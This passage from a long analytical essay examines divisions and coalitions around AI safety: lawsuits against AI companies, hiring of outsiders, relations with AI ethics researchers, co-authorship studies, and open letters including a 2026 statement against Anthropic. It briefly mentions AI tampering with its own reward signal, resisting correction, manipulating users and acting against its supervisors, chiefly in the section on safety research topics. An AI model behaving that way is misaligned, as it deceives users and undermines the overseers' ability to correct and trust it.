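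### A dispute about suing AI companies

The same discussion turned into an argument about whether suing the companies would help, though everyone in it seems to have accepted that AI could be catastrophic.

Hernandez wanted AI safety researchers to help people who sue over harm from AI, for instance by providing forensic evidence or expert testimony. She mentioned the parents of Adam Raine, who sued OpenAI after their son's suicide. The commenter who had recommended a beginner's mind was sceptical, arguing that lawsuits push a company into a "defensive, compliance mindset", so that it stops asking whether its systems will remain safe as they become more capable.

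Another participant replied that this was an argument against suing any company. The sceptic said AI was a special case, because safe development is unusually hard to standardise and courts have so little experience of it. The other participant pointed out that AI companies have no experience of safely building human-level AI either. When asked whether they could now see why the argument applied only to AI, the participant answered, "No. I don't understand." The two used the same forum and vocabulary and both worried about extinction, but they still could not follow each other's reasoning on this point.

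The supporter of lawsuits against AI companies and the sceptic made more progress once the supporter explained their purpose. They were meant to slow the companies drastically and develop the law around them, so that society would have some control by the time anyone could build human-level AI. The sceptic recognised this as a probable crux, and did not expect lawsuits to slow anybody down, since AI companies can afford excellent lawyers and absorb large losses. Suing could also ruin the AI safety community's relationships with people inside the companies.

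The reply was that the companies' reputations would suffer more than their finances. Public attitudes can change suddenly once people realise that others share their concerns. As for relationships, a company that takes offence at a legitimate claim was probably not going to listen to its safety staff anyway. The sceptic thought employees could reasonably see bad faith if campaigners backed a grieving family's case mainly to obstruct the company.

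The legal scholar Ramakrishnan explains that governments currently do little to control AI before its release, so the most advanced systems fall largely under tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, which can be stricter than what is common. A developer therefore cannot rely on its competitors having been equally careless. If it ignores a respected voluntary standard, such as the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, that may count against it in court. A company preoccupied with compliance would then have some reason to test its systems properly, but it would also have a reason to discourage staff from writing down their worries, because an opponent's lawyers might read them.

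Lawyers can get such documents through discovery, which lets each side in a lawsuit obtain relevant records from the other. Mostly for this reason, the sceptic had recently come to think lawyers more useful. A lawyer who demands a company's safety records needs somebody to explain which test logs should exist and what a gap in them means. The Law-a-thon had asked its technical participants to identify this kind of record. A lawyer and a researcher could do that together without agreeing on whether AI development should slow down.

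Hernandez also supported the lawsuits because they are already under way and she regards them as the only way the families can get redress. She refused to treat the deaths as a side issue, even if a larger danger might be close. The cases had also helped her start productive conversations with policymakers about AI that manipulates its users. She and the sceptic disagree about how soon the worst could happen and what they owe to people harmed in the meantime, and explaining extinction risk again would not resolve that disagreement.

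### Getting hired by an AI safety organisation

Experienced managers have trouble even entering AI safety work. Senior people in the field had recognised for some time that the community kept others out. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, which took place between March 2023 and February 2024, 8 of the 17 experts called the community too insular when asked about its mistakes. More may have agreed, since the interviewer counted only people who raised the subject themselves. Two of the eight said that the community's computer scientists and mathematicians undervalue other disciplines. Two others complained of jargon that puts people off, such as "p(doom)" for the probability of catastrophe. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that some people kept the community insular on purpose, to avoid working with those they considered stupid. The sample was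 not representative, and it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which several interviewees criticised.

Two years later Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili looked at how this affects hiring. They approached roughly 20 AI safety organisations about jobs in operations, management and similar work. Their first report, in 2026, drew on seven interviews and one written reply. Linnik and Ismaili both had management experience and were trying to enter the field themselves, which they acknowledged made them more likely to find a barrier. Most of the organisations worked on policy or on recruiting people to the field, so the results are weak evidence about technical laboratories.

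The most reliable way into these jobs was a personal connection. Four respondents said so outright, and all but one of the others implied it. Some organisations had advertised openly but got few applications, or candidates who knew too little about the field. AI-written applications had made it harder to tell from a form whether someone could think clearly. One leader reported no shortage and had filled the last vacancy through a referral. Referrals work well for the organisation but don't help experienced outsiders who lack contacts.

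Senior people seem to depend on contacts the most. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, estimated in 2025 that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones. Someone with 20 years in government may therefore never hear about the job that suits them.

Even when these professionals do apply, hiring managers who have spent most of their careers in AI safety or effective altruism may find it hard to judge experience in consulting, government or industry. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the follow-up study by Linnik and Ismaili, describes the same problem from the applicants' side. One person with about 15 years in digital products met organisations that could not think of any use for those skills. Another was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what would count. A third went through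 eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A commenter on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* was struck by how much persistence people needed just to get started.

Employers have some reason to be cautious. One organisation told Linnik and Ismaili that candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Small organisations may also have nobody free to manage new staff, as Barnes noted in a February 2026 comment on *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. Barnes added that applicants with great credentials often lack the field knowledge that jobs require.

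But hiring from inside causes problems too. Some organisations had researchers managing people out of a sense of duty, or operations staff with no previous operations experience whose work others had to correct. One person joined a six-year-old organisation that had no written record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former employees to reconstruct the history. An experienced administrator would probably have started keeping such records in the first month. Another respondent had been teaching colleagues ordinary management practices from other sectors, and said the work involved a lot of friction but could be very valuable.

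### Mission alignment and vocabulary

Employers often say they want "mission alignment". At its simplest, this means that a candidate cares about preventing an AI catastrophe and would put that ahead of other goals. In practice, it also means thinking about the problem in roughly the way the organisation does. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025) lists questions that hiring managers ask themselves. Some are about beliefs, such as whether the candidate worries about catastrophic risks and has thought about how soon they might arise. Managers also ask how much they will have to argue about strategy with someone who just doesn't "get" some things.

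The organisations that Linnik and Ismaili interviewed disagreed about how much a candidate's commitment to the mission should count. Some put it first, because a new employee can learn about the field but may never come to care about it. Others put competence first, reasoning that anyone willing to accept the pay and prospects of an AI safety job has already shown commitment. Linnik and Ismaili also suspected that some employers assume candidates who know little about the field don't care about its mission.

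When commitment to AI safety and knowledge of the community's vocabulary come together, it is easy to mistake one for the other. A post by gergo lists terms, books and people that newcomers should know, including "recursive self-improvement" and "scout mindset", the habit of trying to see things as they are instead of defending one's position. David Kristoffersson, who hired for a small AI safety organisation, replied that he cared very much whether candidates took AI risk seriously and had thought about it, but not whether they knew the community's language. He would expect an applicant to understand that AI might develop very fast, but not to know that people in the field call this "takeoff speed".

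A retired civil servant could pass Kristoffersson's test by saying that AI might improve too quickly for any ministry to respond. The same person might fail a vocabulary test that someone who had memorised the terms would pass. Five people involved in hiring told Linnik and Ismaili about questions that measured familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. One applicant had been trying different descriptions of the same career, depending on whether an employer seemed to want alignment or competence. This is the behaviour jenn feared from grant applicants, and employers encourage it when they don't explain what they are looking for.

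For senior posts, gergo expects many employers to choose a less experienced insider over an experienced professional who might argue about which AI risks matter most, on the assumption that older people are harder to persuade. An employer who thinks this way treats a newcomer's disagreement as a problem, when mutual respect would mean sometimes changing the plan in response. A team of six cannot debate its purpose every week, but a newcomer who never disagrees about strategy is unlikely to correct mistakes in it. Commenters differed over how common prejudice against older people is. One had often met young effective altruists who assumed that older people were closed-minded, while another, who had just turned 50, had found people receptive.

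### Learning the field in weeks

Several employers in the 2026 interviews said that a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety for most management and operations jobs within weeks. Professional judgement and outside contacts take years or decades to acquire, so on this view it makes sense to hire for those and teach the rest. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with other institutions. This person knew enough to do the job within weeks and went on to make the organisation much more efficient.

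A commenter doubted that this could work without a lot of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who disagreed had low standards. In the same discussion, a former head of AI Safety ANZ, a small group in Australia and New Zealand, said that a few weeks' study would miss how wildly people in the field differ in the way they see the world. The former head had once reduced each outlook to a few bullet points and felt that they understood it, and said that a newcomer who did the same would be "just kidding" themselves.

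These claims conflict less when we consider the person's job. The former head thought an accountant could do well without ever understanding strategy, as long as everyone accepted that they would remain an accountant. Problems arise when the organisation promotes the accountant or another organisation hires them for a more influential job. An AI safety organisation that recruits for such posts similarly thinks that experts in finance, law or personnel usually need no background in AI safety, but that programme managers do, because they have to notice valuable opportunities that nobody has described to them.

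People who manage researchers fall between these groups, and the employers disagreed about them. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without a research background, while another thought seniority mattered more. The research on team cognition supports part of each view, since a manager needs to understand the team's work but can do that without adopting anyone's view of the distant future. Neither employer had compared the two kinds of hire, and the success story about the newcomer comes from the organisation that chose them.

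Talking to people in the field may teach newcomers things that reading does not, such as which objections the supporters of an argument find difficult. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* describes a mid-career project manager in Germany who had learned about AI risk from books, articles and podcasts. The manager applied for the course partly to find out whether the arguments held up among people who think about them seriously.

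Some professionals can contribute without joining the community. A commenter on the post by gergo connects lobbyists who have 20 to 40 years' experience with organisations that need help on a particular policy. She recommends hiring them for a single project. If it goes well, they can stay. If not, the organisation has still had expert help and the lobbyist has a good story about an unusual client. The arrangement spares both sides a long hiring process and any test of whether the lobbyist knows the community's vocabulary. But the organisation must already know which policy it wants, and a lobbyist hired after that choice has little chance to say it was wrong.

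## AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers

Most lawyers and managers who apply to AI safety organisations already accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but many AI ethics researchers do not, although they have studied harm from AI for years. Their field grew quickly from the mid-2010s, as companies and public bodies adopted algorithms that discriminated against people or invaded their privacy. They mostly study systems already in use, asking whom these systems hurt and who should be held responsible. If they can work well with AI safety researchers, cooperation does not require agreement on existential risk.

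### The pause letter and its critics

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. It warned of propaganda, lost jobs, and nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". More than 31,000 people have signed it.

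The first source in the letter's footnotes was a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", whose title compares language models to parrots that produce fluent sentences without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote the paper and included some of the best-known researchers in AI ethics, rejected the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they complained that it ignored what AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds". People who think of a program as a mind may trust it too much and blame it for harm when they should blame the company that built it.

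They also disagreed about who should decide. Gebru and her co-authors wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs and artists whose work companies had taken. They didn't want to leave the decision to academics who depend on Silicon Valley for money. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said that ignoring the harm AI was already doing was a "privilege" not everyone had.

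The Future of Life Institute published its answer, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), on the same day as the statement. Its staff wrote that they were "absolutely not" indifferent to present harms and had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. They accepted that many scientists thought human-level AI was hype, but argued that weaker systems were dangerous too. In 2022, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could also propose new biochemical weapons.

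Gebru and her co-authors wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter did call for companies to be liable for damage and for ways of marking synthetic media, but it didn't mention exploited workers or stolen data. Gebru and her co-authors also called powerful digital minds "imaginary" without arguing that nobody could build them. That dismissal looks worse now that AI has proved hard theorems, though the theorems don't show that AI will escape human control.

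Some of the offence was avoidable. A footnote in the letter gives eugenics as an example of society pausing a technology with "potentially catastrophic" effects. The critics replied that eugenics is a real and harmful practice that continues today. According to the institute, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. Someone who knew the AI ethics literature well would probably have caught the problem with the footnote in a draft.

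The two texts also agree on a good deal. Both ask for a way to tell synthetic media from real media, for companies to be accountable for their products, and for someone other than "unelected tech leaders" to decide how AI develops. Signing a letter is usually the least demanding way to cooperate, but anyone who signed this one also endorsed its explanation of why AI is dangerous. The critics could have supported several of its recommendations if the institute had published them without that explanation.

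A year later, the Future of Life Institute (2024) had moved closer to its critics on one point. It wrote that developers had shown they were mainly committed to speed and competitive advantage, so lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. In 2023, Gebru and colleagues had already blamed the AI race on the profit motive and called for regulation.

### A study of the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed began studying the AI safety community in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding it heavily. Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she said that the community was already close-knit and well placed to have influence, and that the question was what it would do with so much money. Some computer science professors had accepted grants that freed them from teaching for a semester, but had not looked into the ideas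 behind the money.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and four co-authors trace the origins of the AI safety community's central ideas and examine the forums, forecasts, papers and prizes that sustain it. They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, whose moral convictions and claims to knowledge support each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, takes a job building language models and only later notices how much the community shapes what companies and governments think about AI.

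Drawing on the study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers share their materials publicly and document their tests, because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which outsiders cannot check. Ahmed had a similar complaint about disclosure. Scientists who take tobacco industry money have to declare it, but Ahmed and colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. Officials who later discover such a connection have good reason to wonder what else they weren't told.

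Members of the community could reply that explaining how people came to believe something does not show that the belief is false. A student may learn about existential risk from friends and still be right to worry. Community members could also point to the interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, in which AI safety experts disagreed more than describing them as a single community suggests.

AI safety researchers might add that their critics also have a close community, which the study deliberately left out. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. One of the editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that she had collected papers that were proving hard to publish, and that the contributors reviewed each other's work. Her co-editor said earlier reviewers had objected to papers that explicitly discussed power or seemed negative about the research community.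 AI safety researchers had a similar motive for building their own forums, which freed them from what Transformer calls academia's "baggage", but perhaps also from some of its strengths.

### How often the two groups write together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety and ethics researchers are by who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, picked out possible safety and ethics papers by keyword, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. To study collaboration, they kept the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers.

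Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group. They also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58% of these chains. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people and would be easy to lose.

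Their own checks make this conclusion look less secure. When they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from the shape of the whole network, and would exist even without a quarrel between the fields. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had written papers that matched keywords from both fields, so many of them don't clearly belong to either.

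The two groups are modestly separated. A chain of five steps or fewer connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. Such a chain connects only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are, on average, slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

The study does not show why people fail to collaborate. They may reject each other's views, or they may attend different conferences and apply to different funders. Roytburg and Miller suspect that two arguments keep the groups apart. Ethics researchers argue that focusing on extinction distracts from present harms, and engineers say that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes in how they train a model.

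### How much safety research is about extinction

If existential risk is the obstacle, it matters how much safety research depends on it. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, found by November 2023, and sorted them into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as the errors an AI system makes when its data are mislabelled or corrupted. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", such as an AI tampering with its own reward signal or resisting correction, and included the papers that argue directly about extinction. The review gives no separate figure for those papers, but they can only be a small share of the total.

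Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting AI safety as an effort to prevent human extinction excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may lead people who doubt the extinction argument to resist useful safety measures. They prefer to treat AI safety as a continuation of the work that made aircraft and medicines safer.

Their method favours this conclusion. They searched academic databases for words such as "safe" and "robust", which brings in work by many engineers outside the AI safety community. They left out LessWrong and most unpublished papers, where that community does much of its writing. A paper's topic is also weak evidence of its author's motives. Someone who fears extinction may spend years on a narrow problem, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward, and never mention extinction in print. This supports the case for cooperation, though, because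 a colleague could work on the same problem without sharing the fear.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction may mean that it could make the public care less about discrimination or fake images, or that it could draw money and officials' time away from these problems.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first version in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms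 than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge. However, the participants only read headlines and stated their concerns. They could worry about both dangers at once, while a ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

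Critics mostly have these institutions in mind. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from existing products. In the discussion with Hendrix, Jacob Metcalf, Burrell's co-editor, estimated that non-profits linked to effective altruism spent $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had asked everyone at an official forum on AI for their probability of doom. Ahmed thought that speculative risks take policymakers' time away from problems with solutions they could already test. In *AI going rogue?* (2025), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil likewise argue that speculation about extinction hampers the regulation of current harms.

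These examples show that people worried about extinction have influence, but none shows that a present harm got less attention as a result. A company might have cut its trust and safety team anyway to save money. Testing the charge would require tracking grants, hearings or regulators' staff over several years and working out what they would otherwise have gone to. In Britain, a present harm may even have drawn more attention to AI in general, since García Martínez of ControlAI credits the scandal over fake sexual images with making politicians take AI more seriously.

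Some people in AI safety have the opposite fear, that other causes will distract from the biggest risks. Qureshi, introducing an interview on the EA Forum, describes a growing movement against AI that includes trade unions worried about jobs and environmentalists fighting data centres. The AI safety community is divided over whether these causes are a distraction. Each group would like the other's supporters but worries about losing control of the agenda.

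### Agreeing on policies and leaving the reasons aside

Two years before the pause letter, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that people who worry about AI's present effects and people who worry about its distant ones should adopt the same policies without settling whose reasons are right. They were applying Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement to AI, and they thought it most useful when action is urgent and agreement on principles is unlikely soon.

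Both groups might support a rule that companies must label synthetic media, an ethics researcher because of fake sexual images and a safety researcher because a future AI might use fake videos to manipulate voters. A disclosure rule is harder to agree on. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to reveal their training data, which would help artists find out whether a company had used their work. The pause letter called for governments to track the most capable systems and the largest concentrations of computing power. A legislature can put both requirements in one law, but a regulator with ten inspectors must decide which to enforce first, and to do that it needs to know the law's main purpose.

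Stix and Maas saw this weakness themselves. They called an agreement a stopgap and warned that it might suddenly break down when a new question arises. They also feared that careless drafting would produce one more set of broad principles with little effect on policy. Their case rests on two further assumptions, that AI policy is urgent and that the deeper debate won't be settled soon. A critic who thinks, as Ahmed told Hendrix, that the urgency is manufactured would reject the first assumption.

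The Future of Life Institute tried something similar in October 2023, when it and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, published a letter asking for three American policies to address "both present harms and emerging threats". The letter shows that the institute could find a partner with broader concerns, but not that it had won over Gebru or Bender, because Encode Justice wasn't one of the pause letter's leading critics. The institute's later declarations drew on wider political coalitions.

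### A shared report and a shared conference

In 2025 and 2026, the joint efforts that most directly involved both AI safety and AI ethics researchers were a report and a conference. Neither commits anyone to a policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among its reviewers the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which work largely on AI's present effects on society. It also lists SaferAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which are more concerned with extreme risks. Reviewers can comment on a draft without endorsing the result, so the list shows only that these organisations were willing to work on the same text.

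Roytburg and Miller complained that the previous edition concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. That seems too harsh, since the edition's writers included Deborah Raji, a prominent researcher on holding AI companies to account, and, according to *Studying People to Study AI*, the edition called for better records of the harm that deepfakes do.

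The conference belongs to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name deliberately joins the two fields. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) count the association among existing attempts to connect them. They compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend starting with problems like these, and do not try to reconcile the two groups' philosophies.

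They also warn that groups can attend the same conference and still not engage with each other if they hold separate sessions and divide up the work. Roytburg and Miller praised the association for bringing the fields together but noted that its call for papers, like those of other conferences, still put safety and ethics in different tracks. They would like sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together. Safety researchers' methods for examining the inside of a model could help ethics researchers look for bias. Ethics researchers know how to consult the public, which would help in deciding whose values an AI should follow.

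*Studying People to Study AI* gives some idea of how well people at the conference understand each other's work. It surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through the 2026 conference, and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers from all backgrounds agreed that the field needs more evidence from interviews, surveys and experiments with people. But technical researchers tended to value such evidence less and collaborated across disciplines less often. The interviewees had volunteered and were probably more interested in this kind of research than most of their colleagues, so the real gap between technical researchers and the rest may be wider.

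The paper gives an example of what technical researchers can miss. Computer scientists spent years building tools that explain an AI system's decisions, assuming that people who saw the explanations would use the system better. When other researchers tested this on people, they found that explanations could make users rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. A safety researcher who wants humans to supervise a powerful AI needs to know this, whatever they think about human extinction. They could learn it from an ethics researcher who considers extinction a fantasy, provided the safety researcher accepts that a study of ordinary users can show that a technical solution doesn't work.

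## Open letters and political coalitions

People can sign the same open letter without ever meeting, whereas researchers who go to the same conference at least hear one another's talks. In November 2026 Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, signed the same three sentences as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Organisers can get such people to sign the same letter by asking very little of them, but a government can't tell from a list of names what to do next.

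### Three statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word sentence calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted experts to see how many others shared that concern. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

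The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". They included Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

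The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic began trading. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

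More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter. They include the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI, three winners of the Fields Medal, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind effective altruism and rationalism, also signed, as did Soares. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who heads the center, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center said it had "joined" the coalition, but six days later it acknowledged in the newsletter that it had led the statement.

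| Statement | What the signers endorsed | Where the word "extinction" appears | Unlikely partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | In the sentence itself | Heads of AI companies and scientists alarmed by their products |
| October 2025 | Banning superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Only in the introduction | Steve Bannon and Susan Rice |
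| November 2026 | Rejecting Anthropic's claim to be a safe company and its attempt to amass power | Nowhere | Campaigners for a pause and people who want AI built faster |

The organisers found more varied partners as they gave less prominence to extinction, the most contentious of their reasons. But three texts from two organisers are too few to establish a trend, and there is less reason to mention extinction in a statement about one company.

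### What the signers did not have to share

Even the 2023 sentence allowed more disagreement than its wording suggests. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, is a danger that deserves serious attention without panic.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, the first name on the 2026 list, disagrees more openly with his fellow signatories. Pinker (2026) had argued in September, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. He thought predictions of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising until a machine knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through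 observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that the case for worry needs only the common-sense claim that each GPT model is more intelligent than the last. Alexander accepted that progress must level off eventually, but argued that nobody has a good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, a sum GPT-4 then did easily. Alexander complained of "a surprising amount of trouble" in conveying this argument and called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

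Alexander and Pinker had been arguing for at least four years, and Alexander plainly didn't think Pinker could state his position fairly. Yet six weeks later Pinker signed a statement alongside Soares, whose view of the danger is at least as pessimistic as Alexander's. Signing did not change Pinker's opinion. Five days later he published another essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on the difference between AI safety and AI doom, and later that week he was a guest on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

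He could do all this consistently because the statement attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic. Someone who finds the warning exaggerated can still object to a company that issues it and then races ahead. Signers of ControlAI's statement for British parliamentarians have similar freedom.

The phrase "self-serving regulation" is just as open to different readings. According to Constantin, the center's own complaint was that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Advocates of open-source AI, who also signed, more often complain that large developers want strict rules because small competitors cannot afford to follow them. American legislators have similarly agreed on the word "feasible" and left others to work out what it requires.

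### When the signers have to choose

The 2023 signers agreed that the risk should be a priority, but their 22-word statement did not address whether an AI company should go on building more powerful systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed and went on building them. He need not have broken any promise, because someone can treat extinction as a global priority and still believe, as Anthropic has long argued, that it is better to have a developer that cares about safety among the leaders than to leave the lead to others. Three and a half years later, the center that had collected his signature organised a statement against his company, whose conduct it thinks makes the danger worse.

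The 2025 statement makes a definite demand, but its two conditions are easier to endorse than to apply. A government would have to decide how many scientists must agree to form a broad consensus, and whether an opinion poll, an election or a referendum counts as public consent. Bannon and Rice would probably want different people to make those decisions.

The 2026 signers would give incompatible answers if asked what a legislature should do about Anthropic. The PauseAI leaders want every company to stop, while Verdon wants AI built faster. Some open-source advocates might want Anthropic to release its models for anyone to modify, which many safety researchers would consider more dangerous than the present arrangement. These differences matter less to an investor, who can "reject" Anthropic by not buying its shares, than to a legislator, who has to vote on a specific text.

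Anthropic had answered a similar charge two months earlier, when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. The policy is a weaker defence against the November statement, because the center charges, among other things, that Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause from the policy in February.

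The share sale went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised by going public. A statement published the day before could hardly have prevented the sale. The statement may matter more to people deciding whether to work for Anthropic or how far to trust its advice on regulation, but it is too early to tell.

Wilson, who campaigns for more public outreach on AI risk, recalls that the 2023 statement received wide coverage but that existential risk mostly dropped out of the major media over the next two years. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most journalists described it as a corporate power struggle. The list of signatories outlasted the coverage, and ControlAI's advisers were still handing it to British lawmakers two years after the statement was published.

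### Allies with other worries

Campaigners who want a law eventually need voters as well as prominent signatories. In March 2026, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer contrasts such efforts with Leading the Future, a network of political committees that AI executives and investors support. The network has reported raising more than $75 million.

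Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the AI safety movement alone can never match the industry's money and influence. He wants its campaigners to join with people who are worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these everyday worries "symptoms" of a few unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power, a problem that people afraid of extinction have also been trying to address. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result.

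John Sherman, who now leads the AI Risk Network, reaches the same conclusion from a different starting point. His main worry is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that subject. Transformer gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is being built behind the school, nobody knows what one child is doing on ChatGPT, and another child talks of leaving college to work in construction. Sherman wants campaigners to start with the problems such families already have, and preferably to send someone from the family's own community.

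Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement that takes on everyone's concerns about AI will drop catastrophic risk, the concern that AI safety exists to address. Popular measures, such as a halt to data centres or new rules on child safety, are not necessarily good ways to prevent catastrophe. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and most people's existing, if vague, support for regulating AI, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He admits that insiders know far more about the subject than everyone else and that he has no solution to this.

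McCoy is probably right that Congress will not wait for the public to study superintelligence. But Leicht's fear is also reasonable, because allies with a common opponent may want different remedies. A law that stopped employers from replacing staff with AI would please worried workers but might do nothing to stop a laboratory from building superintelligence. One Transformer reader rejected McCoy's comparison of symptoms and disease, arguing that an AI acting against its supervisors is a different problem from unemployment. The reader also argued that organisers' usual advice to "center the most impacted" makes little sense when extinction would affect everyone equally.

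Another reader worried that a movement made up of left-wing causes would have little influence on a right-wing administration. The reader thought the populist right could be just as alarmed if campaigners addressed it in its own terms. Bannon's signature in 2025 suggests that part of the populist right is already alarmed.

A third reader, who identified as a "normie", said that outsiders who join AI safety organisations but don't accept the predictions of doom are "made to feel crazy or ostracized". This is one person's account, but it points to a limit on any broad coalition. People can join the same protest without resolving such differences, but the differences are harder to set aside when they work together every day.

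### Agreement on the risk, disagreement about speech

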